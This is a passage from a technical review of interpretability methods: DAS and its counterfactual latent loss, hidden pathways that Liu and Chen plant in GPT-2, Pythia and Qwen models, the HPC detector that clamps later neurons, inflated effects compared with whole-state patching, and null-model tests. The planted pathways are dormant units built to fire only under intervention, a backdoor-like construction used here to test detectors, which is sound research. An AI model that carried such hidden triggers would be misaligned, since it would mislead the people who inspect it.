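Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS. For each training pair, the hypothesised algorithm determines which values its variables should have after the patch. The researcher averages natural activations that have those values to get a target, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the patched activation $\hat{h}$ for differing from this target in position or direction:

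$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

DAS then minimises its usual loss plus $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

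Grant and colleagues trained on simulated activations using only a version of the penalty that applies to the causal dimensions. The distance along those dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA was above 99% for both. The resulting maps also worked better on classes left out of training.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has limits. It reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The target also depends on the hypothesis, because the hypothesised algorithm determines which natural activations are averaged.

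### Planting pathways that ordinary prompts never use

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Their two tasks were subject-verb agreement and a gender task, in which the model continues prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

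Each planted unit sits in a layer after the intervention and reads the normalised input $x$ of that layer's MLP at the last position. It computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b),$$

where $u$ is a direction and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 2.0 and $b$ is 2.1, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt and fires only when an intervention pushes $u \cdot x$ above 2.1. The model's ordinary answers therefore stay the same. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half of them read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so exaggerating a natural change can trigger them. The others read directions with very little natural variation.

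Liu and Chen varied where the planted units send their output. Some pathways consist of new units that write directly to the output. Others push either one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call both kinds unit-visible, because at least one unit does something it never does on natural prompts. An in-range pathway spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is unnatural.

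Liu and Chen labeled each intervention by running it with the pathways on and then off. Suppose a patch should change "is" to "are", and the logit difference is 4 with the pathways on and −1 with them off. The right answer depended on the planted pathways, so this is a wrong-mechanism success. If the second value is 1.5 instead, the model still gives the right answer with the pathways off, but they supplied 2.5 of the 4. Liu and Chen call an intervention pathway-dominated when the pathways supply more than half the logit difference, as they do here.

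### Distance from natural activations is a poor guide

These labels let us test whether a detector can pick out the wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen report AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and local PCA distance at the intervention site scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often require a larger one. On the agreement task, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across the two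 tasks.

The same nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances did better, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked which interventions were pathway-dominated. These distances can indicate that an edit is unusual, but they are much less useful for checking why it succeeded.

Researchers already use similar checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions partly by reporting that the edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and nearly the same length. This is good evidence against gross disruption, but Liu and Chen's results suggest it can't rule out a hidden pathway.

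*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score responses, flags a patch by its Mahalanobis distance. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the responses' scores. Patches that change the answer will usually exceed 10%, so the rule would label most of those it flags pernicious, including harmless ones.

### Clamping the later layers

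Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), the detector that Liu and Chen propose, tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity after the intervention. It needs no labels:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last position, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and record its answer and logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}$.
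3. Repeat the intervention while clamping every later neuron to the range recorded for that answer. Clamp one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the clamped output of earlier ones. Call the new logit difference $\mathrm{LD}_{\Pi}$.
4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on natural prompts:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\Pi})\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|\mathrm{LD}(x)|}.$$

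If the logit difference falls from 4 to −0.5 and the typical margin is 3, HPC is 4.5/3 = 1.5. In Grant and colleagues' small network, clamping $u_3$ to its natural value of 0 would reduce the score to zero after the first patch but would not change the score after the second.

For in-range pathways, Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each layer's activation onto a surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural activations for that answer. The table gives the AUROC for wrong-mechanism successes, with ranges covering the three kinds of unit-visible pathway:

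| Model and task | Local PCA distance, unit-visible | HPC, unit-visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
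| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

HPC is much more accurate than distance when single units leave their range, partly because Liu and Chen define the label by switching off the pathway. Clamping a new unit that was always silent does almost the same thing, since its natural range is 0. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check. The scores are also averages over separate set-ups. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all set-ups, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for unit-visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task.

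The in-range pathways are the harder test. An example from Grant and colleagues shows why clamping each neuron separately can fail. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4,$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. Copying $h_2 = 3$ from the activation (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes $y$ from 1 to −1. Both 1 and 3 are ordinary values for these neurons, but $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$ never occur together. Limiting each to its own range would not restore the cancellation.

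Projection can detect some combinations of this kind, and it helped considerably on the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, it remained near chance in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, though few of the Qwen2.5-7B set-ups had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

### DAS finds shortcuts when they exist

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated when the pathways were unit-visible, compared with 6% to 25% when they were in-range. The DAS objective rewards only the predicted answer, not use of the model's normal route, so a high IIA in these models is no evidence that DAS found the normal mechanism.

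DAS relied less on the unit-visible shortcuts for agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger. These shortcuts dominated at most 7% of successes in GPT-2, but 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, about 46% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The percentages also depend on how strong the shortcuts are. Liu and Chen calibrated the unit-visible shortcuts so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3, and did not test weaker ones.

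They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. On the gender task, the restricted version of DAS still changed the answer on 8% to 26% of examples with unit-visible pathways, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

Liu and Chen reduced the problem in GPT-2 by penalising unnatural activity in later MLP layers, whereas Grant and colleagues penalise divergence at the intervention site. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, the pathway-dominated share of ordinary DAS successes fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so ordinary DAS could usually find the normal route when the penalty discouraged the shortcut. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still had at least 92% of its successes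 dominated by the pathway.

### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

Planted pathways show that an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism and provide known cases for testing detectors, but they don't show how often such pathways exist in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin.

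For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. When restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B excluded only the original DAS direction and one direction of natural variation, it succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes scored above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' argument that a genuine signal can extend beyond a few main directions.

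In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, but at most 2.6% when it kept each neuron within that range. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence that these interventions rarely depend on MLP neurons leaving their natural range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of neurons.

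Qwen2.5-7B produced some possible cases. With one direction of natural variation excluded, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had scores above 1. Excluding four directions gave similar results. All occurred at the last token after layer 20 and involved normally active neurons driven beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen can't confirm the mechanism, and later components may react to the clamping, so they call these cases candidates.

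HPC can also exceed 1 without the answer changing. If clamping reduces a logit difference from 9 to 3 and the typical margin is 3, HPC is 2, but the model still gives the same answer with a normal margin. The candidates had larger margins than whole-state patches at the same site, so some may have activated an ordinary mechanism too strongly instead of activating a hidden one. The candidates also lay 2.5 to 7 times further from natural activations than the whole-state patches, but this is weak evidence of a hidden pathway because a whole-state patch copies an activation the model produced.

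HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can also miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position. In six small unmodified models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found many sites where a DAS direction changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. When they froze the attention weights after those sites, 75% of the total DAS effect there disappeared. They say these effects have the behavioural signature of pernicious divergence, and most of the effect depends on attention weights, which HPC doesn't clamp.

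## Is the measured effect larger than the network itself produces?

Patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trained reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models, and distributed alignment search (DAS) had the largest effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the scores for patching the whole activation, and the median ratio was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size.

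Copying a whole activation also copies any direction within it, so it is odd when copying one direction alone has a larger effect. Researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that a direction carries the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the method that chose the direction.

### Copying everything as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as their reference, which copies the entire activation at a site from the source run. It involves no training, so optimizing an objective cannot increase its effect. That effect, $G$, is how far the logit difference moves when the whole activation at that site comes from the source prompt and the rest of the input stays the same. They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds $G$ at the same site, and they call the difference the excess.

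At a complete cut, $G$ equals the total effect $T$ of changing the whole prompt, because once the activations there come from the source run, the rest of the computation and the output match the source run's. If the cut is all positions of one layer, the two prompts must also have the same length and line up word by word. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the last layer's output at the final position the readout. An effect above $T$ at the readout is larger than the network produces even when the entire prompt is replaced.

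Most experiments patch only part of a complete cut, such as a single position. $G$ is then often smaller than $T$, but it can also be larger. In Pythia-410m, copying the whole activations at the adjective and the verb of a film review moved the answer by 120% of $T$ after layer 14 and 122% after layer 15, so a mixture of the two reviews had a larger effect than the complete source review. At such sites, the learned effect has to be compared with the measured $G$, not with $T$.

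### Why a part can do more than the whole

The explanation uses a first-order approximation, which treats the logit difference as a linear function of the activation over the range of the patch. Let $\Delta$ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference, which gives its change per unit of each number in the activation. Adding a small vector $v$ then changes the logit difference by about $w \cdot v$. For the whole activation, $v = \Delta$ and the effect is $w \cdot \Delta$. For one direction $d$ of length 1, the patch adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so the effect is

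$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the direction, and the second is how much the two prompts differ along it. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular directions that together span the activation, their effects add up to that of the whole:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others have a negative total effect.

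Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with an activation of two numbers. The prompts' activations differ only in the first number, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, but the output responds equally to both numbers, so $w = (1, 1)$.

| What the patch copies | Change to the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
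| The direction perpendicular to the best one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Copying the best direction has a larger effect than copying (1, 0), which matches the difference between the prompts exactly. The effect is larger because copying the best direction raises the second number by 0.354, although the prompts do not differ in that number. Copying the perpendicular direction lowers it by the same amount, so copying both leaves it unchanged.

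If the output ignores the first number, so that $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole activation has no effect. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between the two axes still has an effect of 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. This is the simplest form of the subspace illusion, where the first number is the disconnected part and the second is the dormant part.

For a single pair of prompts, the best direction always lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them and the whole has a positive effect, then

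$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1.2 at 45°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°. The formula also holds for the average over many pairs if they share a gradient direction. If they don't, a single direction may be unable to match the effect of the whole activation. For example, if one pair has $w = \Delta = (1, 0)$ and another has $w = \Delta = (0, 1)$, the whole activation has an effect of 1 on each, but no single direction has an average effect above 0.5.

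An excess can also come from a variable the model uses. Let $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (1, -0.2)$, and suppose each number stores such a variable. Copying the first number has an effect of 1, while copying both has an effect of 0.8, because the second variable has an effect of $-0.2$. The decomposition alone does not distinguish this case from the first example, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to test for it.

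### How the training objective selects the excess

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the patched model gives to the source prompt's answer. If the unpatched model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 on the source prompt, a direction that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.51, while one that raises it to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours a direction that makes the answer more probable than the model itself does.

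A squared error with target $T$ is lowest when the patch changes the logit difference by exactly the total effect. Other methods don't use the effect of the patch, such as taking the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt. If the activation changes along the same line for every pair of prompts, this difference lies on that line, and patching along it has, to first order, the same effect as patching the whole activation.

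To isolate the role of the loss, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout with different losses, from the same three starting points. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect objects. This gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. In 1,124 of them, a separate search found a direction whose effect was reliably above $T$.

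DAS with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of those 1,124 cases. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. With squared error, the effect was typically within 3% of $T$. Only the loss changed, so this is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess at the readout.

The exceptions are consistent with the same explanation. In 27 of the 28, the base prompt's answer was "ever", and the models gave it a median probability of less than 1%. Lowering that probability further would have increased the logit difference considerably but hardly reduced the cross-entropy.

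The angle formula's predictions were also accurate. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle on the training pairs before training any direction. In thirteen of the models, the formula's prediction of the largest effect on new pairs was off by a median of 2.1% to 5.6%. The fourteenth, Gemma-2-9B, applies an extra non-linear step to its logits.

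Six of CausalGym's agreement tasks change both the noun and its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". If changing the noun pushed the answer the other way, the effect of a genuine number direction would exceed the total effect $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only the number changed, and the effect of DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the noun as an opposing variable in these tasks, but sentiment and factual recall tasks may have other opposing variables.

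DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 13 models when tested on new sentence templates for the two-name version of the indirect object task. New prompts can reveal a direction that depends on particular names or words, but not one whose effect is too large on every prompt.

### Inside the network

At earlier sites, Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure $G$. They tested one position per phrase, at every second layer, on 78 tasks in the six smallest models. The change of prompt could affect 18,221 of these sites, and DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded $G$ at 16,489 of them. At those sites, the median excess was 0.14 times $T$.

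A low $G$ can be misleading when an answer depends on two positions. In the toy circuit where C needs signals from both A and B, copying A alone has no effect even though the model uses A. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each site together with one other phrase in the same layer and measured how much the site added to the effect. They call the larger of this added effect and $G$ the effect in the best context, $G^*$. The DAS effect still exceeded $G^*$ at 15,998 sites.

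The learned effect again depended on the target of the loss. A squared error with $T$ as its target produced effects above $G$, because most of these sites carry only part of the total effect. When the target was the site's own $G$, the learned effect stayed close to $G$.

Untrained directions can also produce an excess. Leaving out the indirect object tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated two such directions at each site, the average change in the activation and the average gradient. Summed over the sites, their effects were 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of patching the whole state. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the whole-state effect. The excess therefore depends on the choice of direction, and training with cross-entropy is one way to find a direction that produces it.

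Much of the excess effect inside the network comes through attention. After whole-state patching, the attention heads at the last position may still give the patched word a low weight. A learned direction can change the part of the activation that determines this weight, so the last position takes more information from that word.

This happened in Qwen2.5-0.5B with the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and its negative counterpart. At the verb after layer 10, copying the whole activation moved the answer by $0.09T$, while patching the DAS direction moved it by $0.86T$. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their base-run values, the effect of the DAS direction fell to $0.09T$. Across all sites, freezing removed 58% of the excess over $G$, but copying the whole activation kept 90% of its effect.

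DAS also had an effect at 4,300 sites where $G^*$ was not significantly positive. The median effect at these sites was only 0.04 times $T$, but about one in ten exceeded 0.43 times $T$.

### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym's tasks use pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". For each method, Arora and colleagues used 400 training pairs to find a direction for every layer and phrase, then measured how far patching along that direction moved the logit difference on 100 new pairs. A method's score is its best phrase's result in each layer, averaged over layers. In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74 and a linear probe 3.66.

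Arora and colleagues already suspected that much of this lead came from DAS's access to the model's output during training. They repeated the tasks with arbitrary answers, replacing "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give", and subtracted the resulting effect. After the subtraction, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24. DAS also found effects in a model that had not been trained at all. These controls show that DAS can create an effect, but they don't measure how much of its effect at a given site the network would produce by itself.

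Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the benchmark's released code that affected 19 of the 29 tasks. The code swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts, so it sometimes read the wrong word. In a corrected re-run on the five smallest Pythia models, the difference between averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the linear probes reached 96–100%. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching. The correction strengthens the case against the objective, because two of the methods that ignore the output now come close to the whole-state score and only DAS goes well beyond it.

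DAS might still have scored higher because it found better sites. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's measurements for every layer of six models. Whole-state patching had about the same effect at the phrases where DAS did best as at the phrases where patching itself did best. DAS therefore scored higher because it had a larger effect than patching at the same sites, not because it had located the variable better.

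Whole-state patching supported the benchmark's account of how one task works. In this task, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" allows "any" as the next word, while the same sentence beginning with "The" calls for "some". From the DAS results in Pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues inferred that information about "No" moves first to "that", then to "has" and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same path. But from layer 6 to layer 8, DAS also had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$ at the word "No", where whole-state patching had at most 0.06 times $T$ even in its best context. A reader who saw only the DAS results might conclude that the model still relied on the first word in those layers.

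Some apparent excesses may be noise. Tigges and colleagues reported that a sentiment direction recovered 109.8% of the logit difference in Pythia-1.4b. They patched every position of a layer, and patching the whole state there gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and got 114.7%. The interval was wide, from 85% to 137%, because the test had fewer than 30 prompts. It includes 100%, so the result doesn't establish an excess.

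### How accuracy can hide the excess

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only whether the patch produces the predicted answer. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is −2 on the base prompt and 3 on the source prompt, so the total effect $T$ is 5. Patching the whole state at the readout gives a difference of 3. Patching a direction with three times the total effect gives −2 + 15 = 13. Both patches produce "are", so IIA counts each as a success.

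In Tanyel and Ayvaz's readout tests, DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,103 cases. In about half of these (555), DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching. In another 317, both methods were 100% accurate, so IIA could not show the excess.

Where whole-state patching makes mistakes, an intervention with a larger effect can be more accurate because it pushes more answers over the threshold. Depending on the model, median accuracy was 96% to 100% for DAS with cross-entropy, 93% to 97% for whole-state patching, and 86% to 94% for DAS with the squared error. At the readout, whole-state patching is as accurate as the network is on the source prompts. Ranking the two versions of DAS by IIA would favour the one whose effects are much larger than the network's.

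The comparison with whole-activation patching is also limited to tasks like these, where the predicted answer is the correct one for the source prompt. If the predicted answer depends on both prompts, patching a good direction should favour that answer more strongly than patching the whole activation does. For example, the network that adds three numbers might have base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6). Replacing only the sum of the first two numbers should give 12, whereas copying everything at a complete cut gives 15. A direction that isolates that sum will favour 12 more strongly than the whole activation does, as the hypothesis requires. Similarly, in RAVEL the patch must change a city's continent but not its language. Whole-state patching changes both, so its low accuracy there doesn't show that the better-scoring methods have inflated effects.

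### A three-step check

For tasks in which the source prompt supplies the predicted answer, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting each learned effect $e$ as follows:

1. Measure $G^*$ at the same site, with its statistical uncertainty. At a complete cut, use $T$.
2. Report $e/G^*$. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not treat the larger effect as stronger evidence about the site.
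3. If $G^*$ is not reliably above 0 but $e$ is, do not treat $e$ as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also measure how much of the effect disappears when they freeze the attention weights. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, and works for directions found by any method. The table gives their results for DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor and vaccination.

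| Site | DAS effect | $G^*$ | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

A ratio below 1, as in the first row, doesn't count against a direction, because $G^*$ may include an effect that the word has only in combination with another word. In the last row, DAS moved the answer by about half the total effect at a site where whole-state patching did almost nothing. Freezing attention barely reduced this shift, so attention is not the only route.

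### Where the approximation and the reference fail

At the readout, the first-order prediction for whole-state patching had a median error of at most 4% of the true total effect in thirteen of the fourteen models. The main exception to the theory was Gemma-2-9B, which uses a smooth function to keep its logits between −30 and 30. In 47 of its 71 tasks, the best direction had a significantly larger effect than first-order theory allows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed only the cap on the logits, the effect no longer exceeded the theory's limit in any task.

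The approximation is much less reliable inside the network. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, so that maximum is not an upper bound there. The three-step check doesn't depend on the approximation, because $e$ and $G^*$ are both measured by running the model.

The reference also has problems at partial cuts. $G^*$ copies the last token of a phrase and combines it with at most one other phrase. If the network needs three phrases together, or carries the information on an earlier token, $G^*$ can be near 0 at a site the network does use. Patching a partial cut also mixes activations from two prompts, as with the film reviews in Pythia-410m, so even $G$ may not reflect the model's normal computation.

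### A linear prediction taken from the network itself

As in the weather experiments, a linearisation here predicts a response before anyone intervenes. But Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient $w$ from the network they are testing, not from independent equations. If the network matches verbs to the nearest noun, its gradient reflects this rule, and the prediction will agree with the network's behaviour.

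Agreement with the prediction therefore shows mainly that the network is close to linear over the range of the patch. Comparison with whole-state patching can still show that an effect of three times $T$ at the readout is an artifact of the method, because the network's own response there is exactly $T$.

The comparison can't show which variable a direction carries. If the two prompts differ in the grammatical number of both nouns, a direction whose effect equals $G$ could carry either noun's number. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge a similar limit in their rebuilt agreement tasks, which can't separate grammatical number from some other feature of the plural word form.

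A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out the subspace illusion. In the three-neuron network, the activations for inputs of 1 and 5 differ by $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$, and the output weights are $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Copying the whole hidden layer changes the output by 4, and so does patching along the illusory direction, so the ratio is exactly 1. If the researcher defines the site as only the first two neurons, the direction fails the check, because copying both neurons has no effect while patching along the direction still changes the output by 4. The ratio can also exceed 1 for a direction that other evidence supports. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small has a ratio of 140.7/123.6 = 1.14, and Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence of which heads write that signal and which read it.

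## Could the same score arise by chance or from a different explanation?

Comparing an intervention with whole-state patching can show that its effect is larger than the network itself produces, but an effect of normal size can also mislead. A flexible method may find a promising direction in almost any network, and several explanations may fit that direction. To interpret an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, a researcher needs to know what the same method scores where the structure being sought is absent, and how well rival explanations score on the same network.

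### Running the method on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to reflect the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false discoveries and proposes a test for them. The researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, applies the whole method again, including any training or search, and records the score. After doing this for $B$ random networks, the researcher calculates

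$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 99 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p = (3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$. If the trained network were another random one, it would have a 4% chance of ranking in the top four of 100. The added 1 counts the trained network itself, so $p$ can never be 0. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

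The paper demonstrates the test on probes. Probes recovered the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than guessing, but they didn't do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, they did significantly better only in the middle layers. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words are usually nouns or usually appear in positive reviews.

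The same test applies to interventions. Non-linear alignment maps reached a perfect IIA in untrained Pythia models, so an equally high IIA in a trained model would not pass. Rotations stayed at chance in small untrained networks, so a trained model can easily beat that baseline, and doing so may show little more than that it can do the task. If a random network barely distinguishes the prompts, its recovery is hard to compare with the trained model's.

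### What each null model rules out

A random network is one kind of null model, which is a comparison case that lacks the structure the method claims to find. The choice of null model determines what a good result rules out:

| What the researcher randomises | Explanation ruled out | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The method scores as well without training | Which learned feature produced the score? |
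| The weights of one layer | The rest of the network is enough to produce the score | Which learned feature does the layer carry? |
| The labels | The method can fit any answers at all | Could it fit a consistent but wrong rule? |
| The patched direction or subspace | Any direction would do as well | Did the search create the effect? |
| The circuit, keeping its size | Any circuit of that size would do as well | Are there other good circuits? |

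The MLP layer that Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small failed the one-layer comparison, because patching had a larger effect with random weights.

Shuffled labels are a weak control for distributed alignment search (DAS) because they contain no rule, so a direction trained on them should fail on new prompts. A harder control uses labels that follow a rule that wouldn't help the model with its task. The maps in *Parasite Features* succeeded with such labels, since they could make the supposed carry digit change a sum by 7.

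A random direction is an even weaker baseline, and almost any trained direction will beat it. Averaged over all directions in a space of $n$ dimensions, the first-order effect $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$ is $(w \cdot \Delta)/n$. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random direction there has on average 0.13% of the effect of the whole activation. The training itself may have produced the trained direction's effect, so a fair comparison repeats the training under conditions where it should find nothing.

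### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduced formal tests for circuits in 2024. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to underperform it. The test allows any probability between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
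- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had compiled into models passed all three tests. The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for completing a year, both in GPT-2 small, passed none. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test.

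The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model, but ignores by how much. So a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails, while one that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the other half passes. A circuit also passes whenever the test finds no evidence against it, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

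The researchers also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and year-completion circuits were more faithful than most random circuits, even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. This is strong evidence that the choice of connections matters, but weaker evidence that every connection belongs, since the researchers could remove about half of the year-completion circuit without making it less faithful. Telling a good circuit from a random one is also much easier than choosing between two good circuits, where the more faithful one is often the wrong choice.

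### Testing many hypotheses and stopping early

A p-value of 0.04 means little if it is the lowest of many. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carried a variable, testing each separately at the 5% level would still give about seven false positives. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues apply to the connections in a circuit, divides 5% by the number of tests. For 144 heads the threshold becomes 0.00035, and reaching it takes at least 2,879 random networks. Recording only the best head's score in each network requires fewer. The search for the best head is then part of the method being tested, so 99 random networks are enough to test whether GPT-2 small's best score is unusual.

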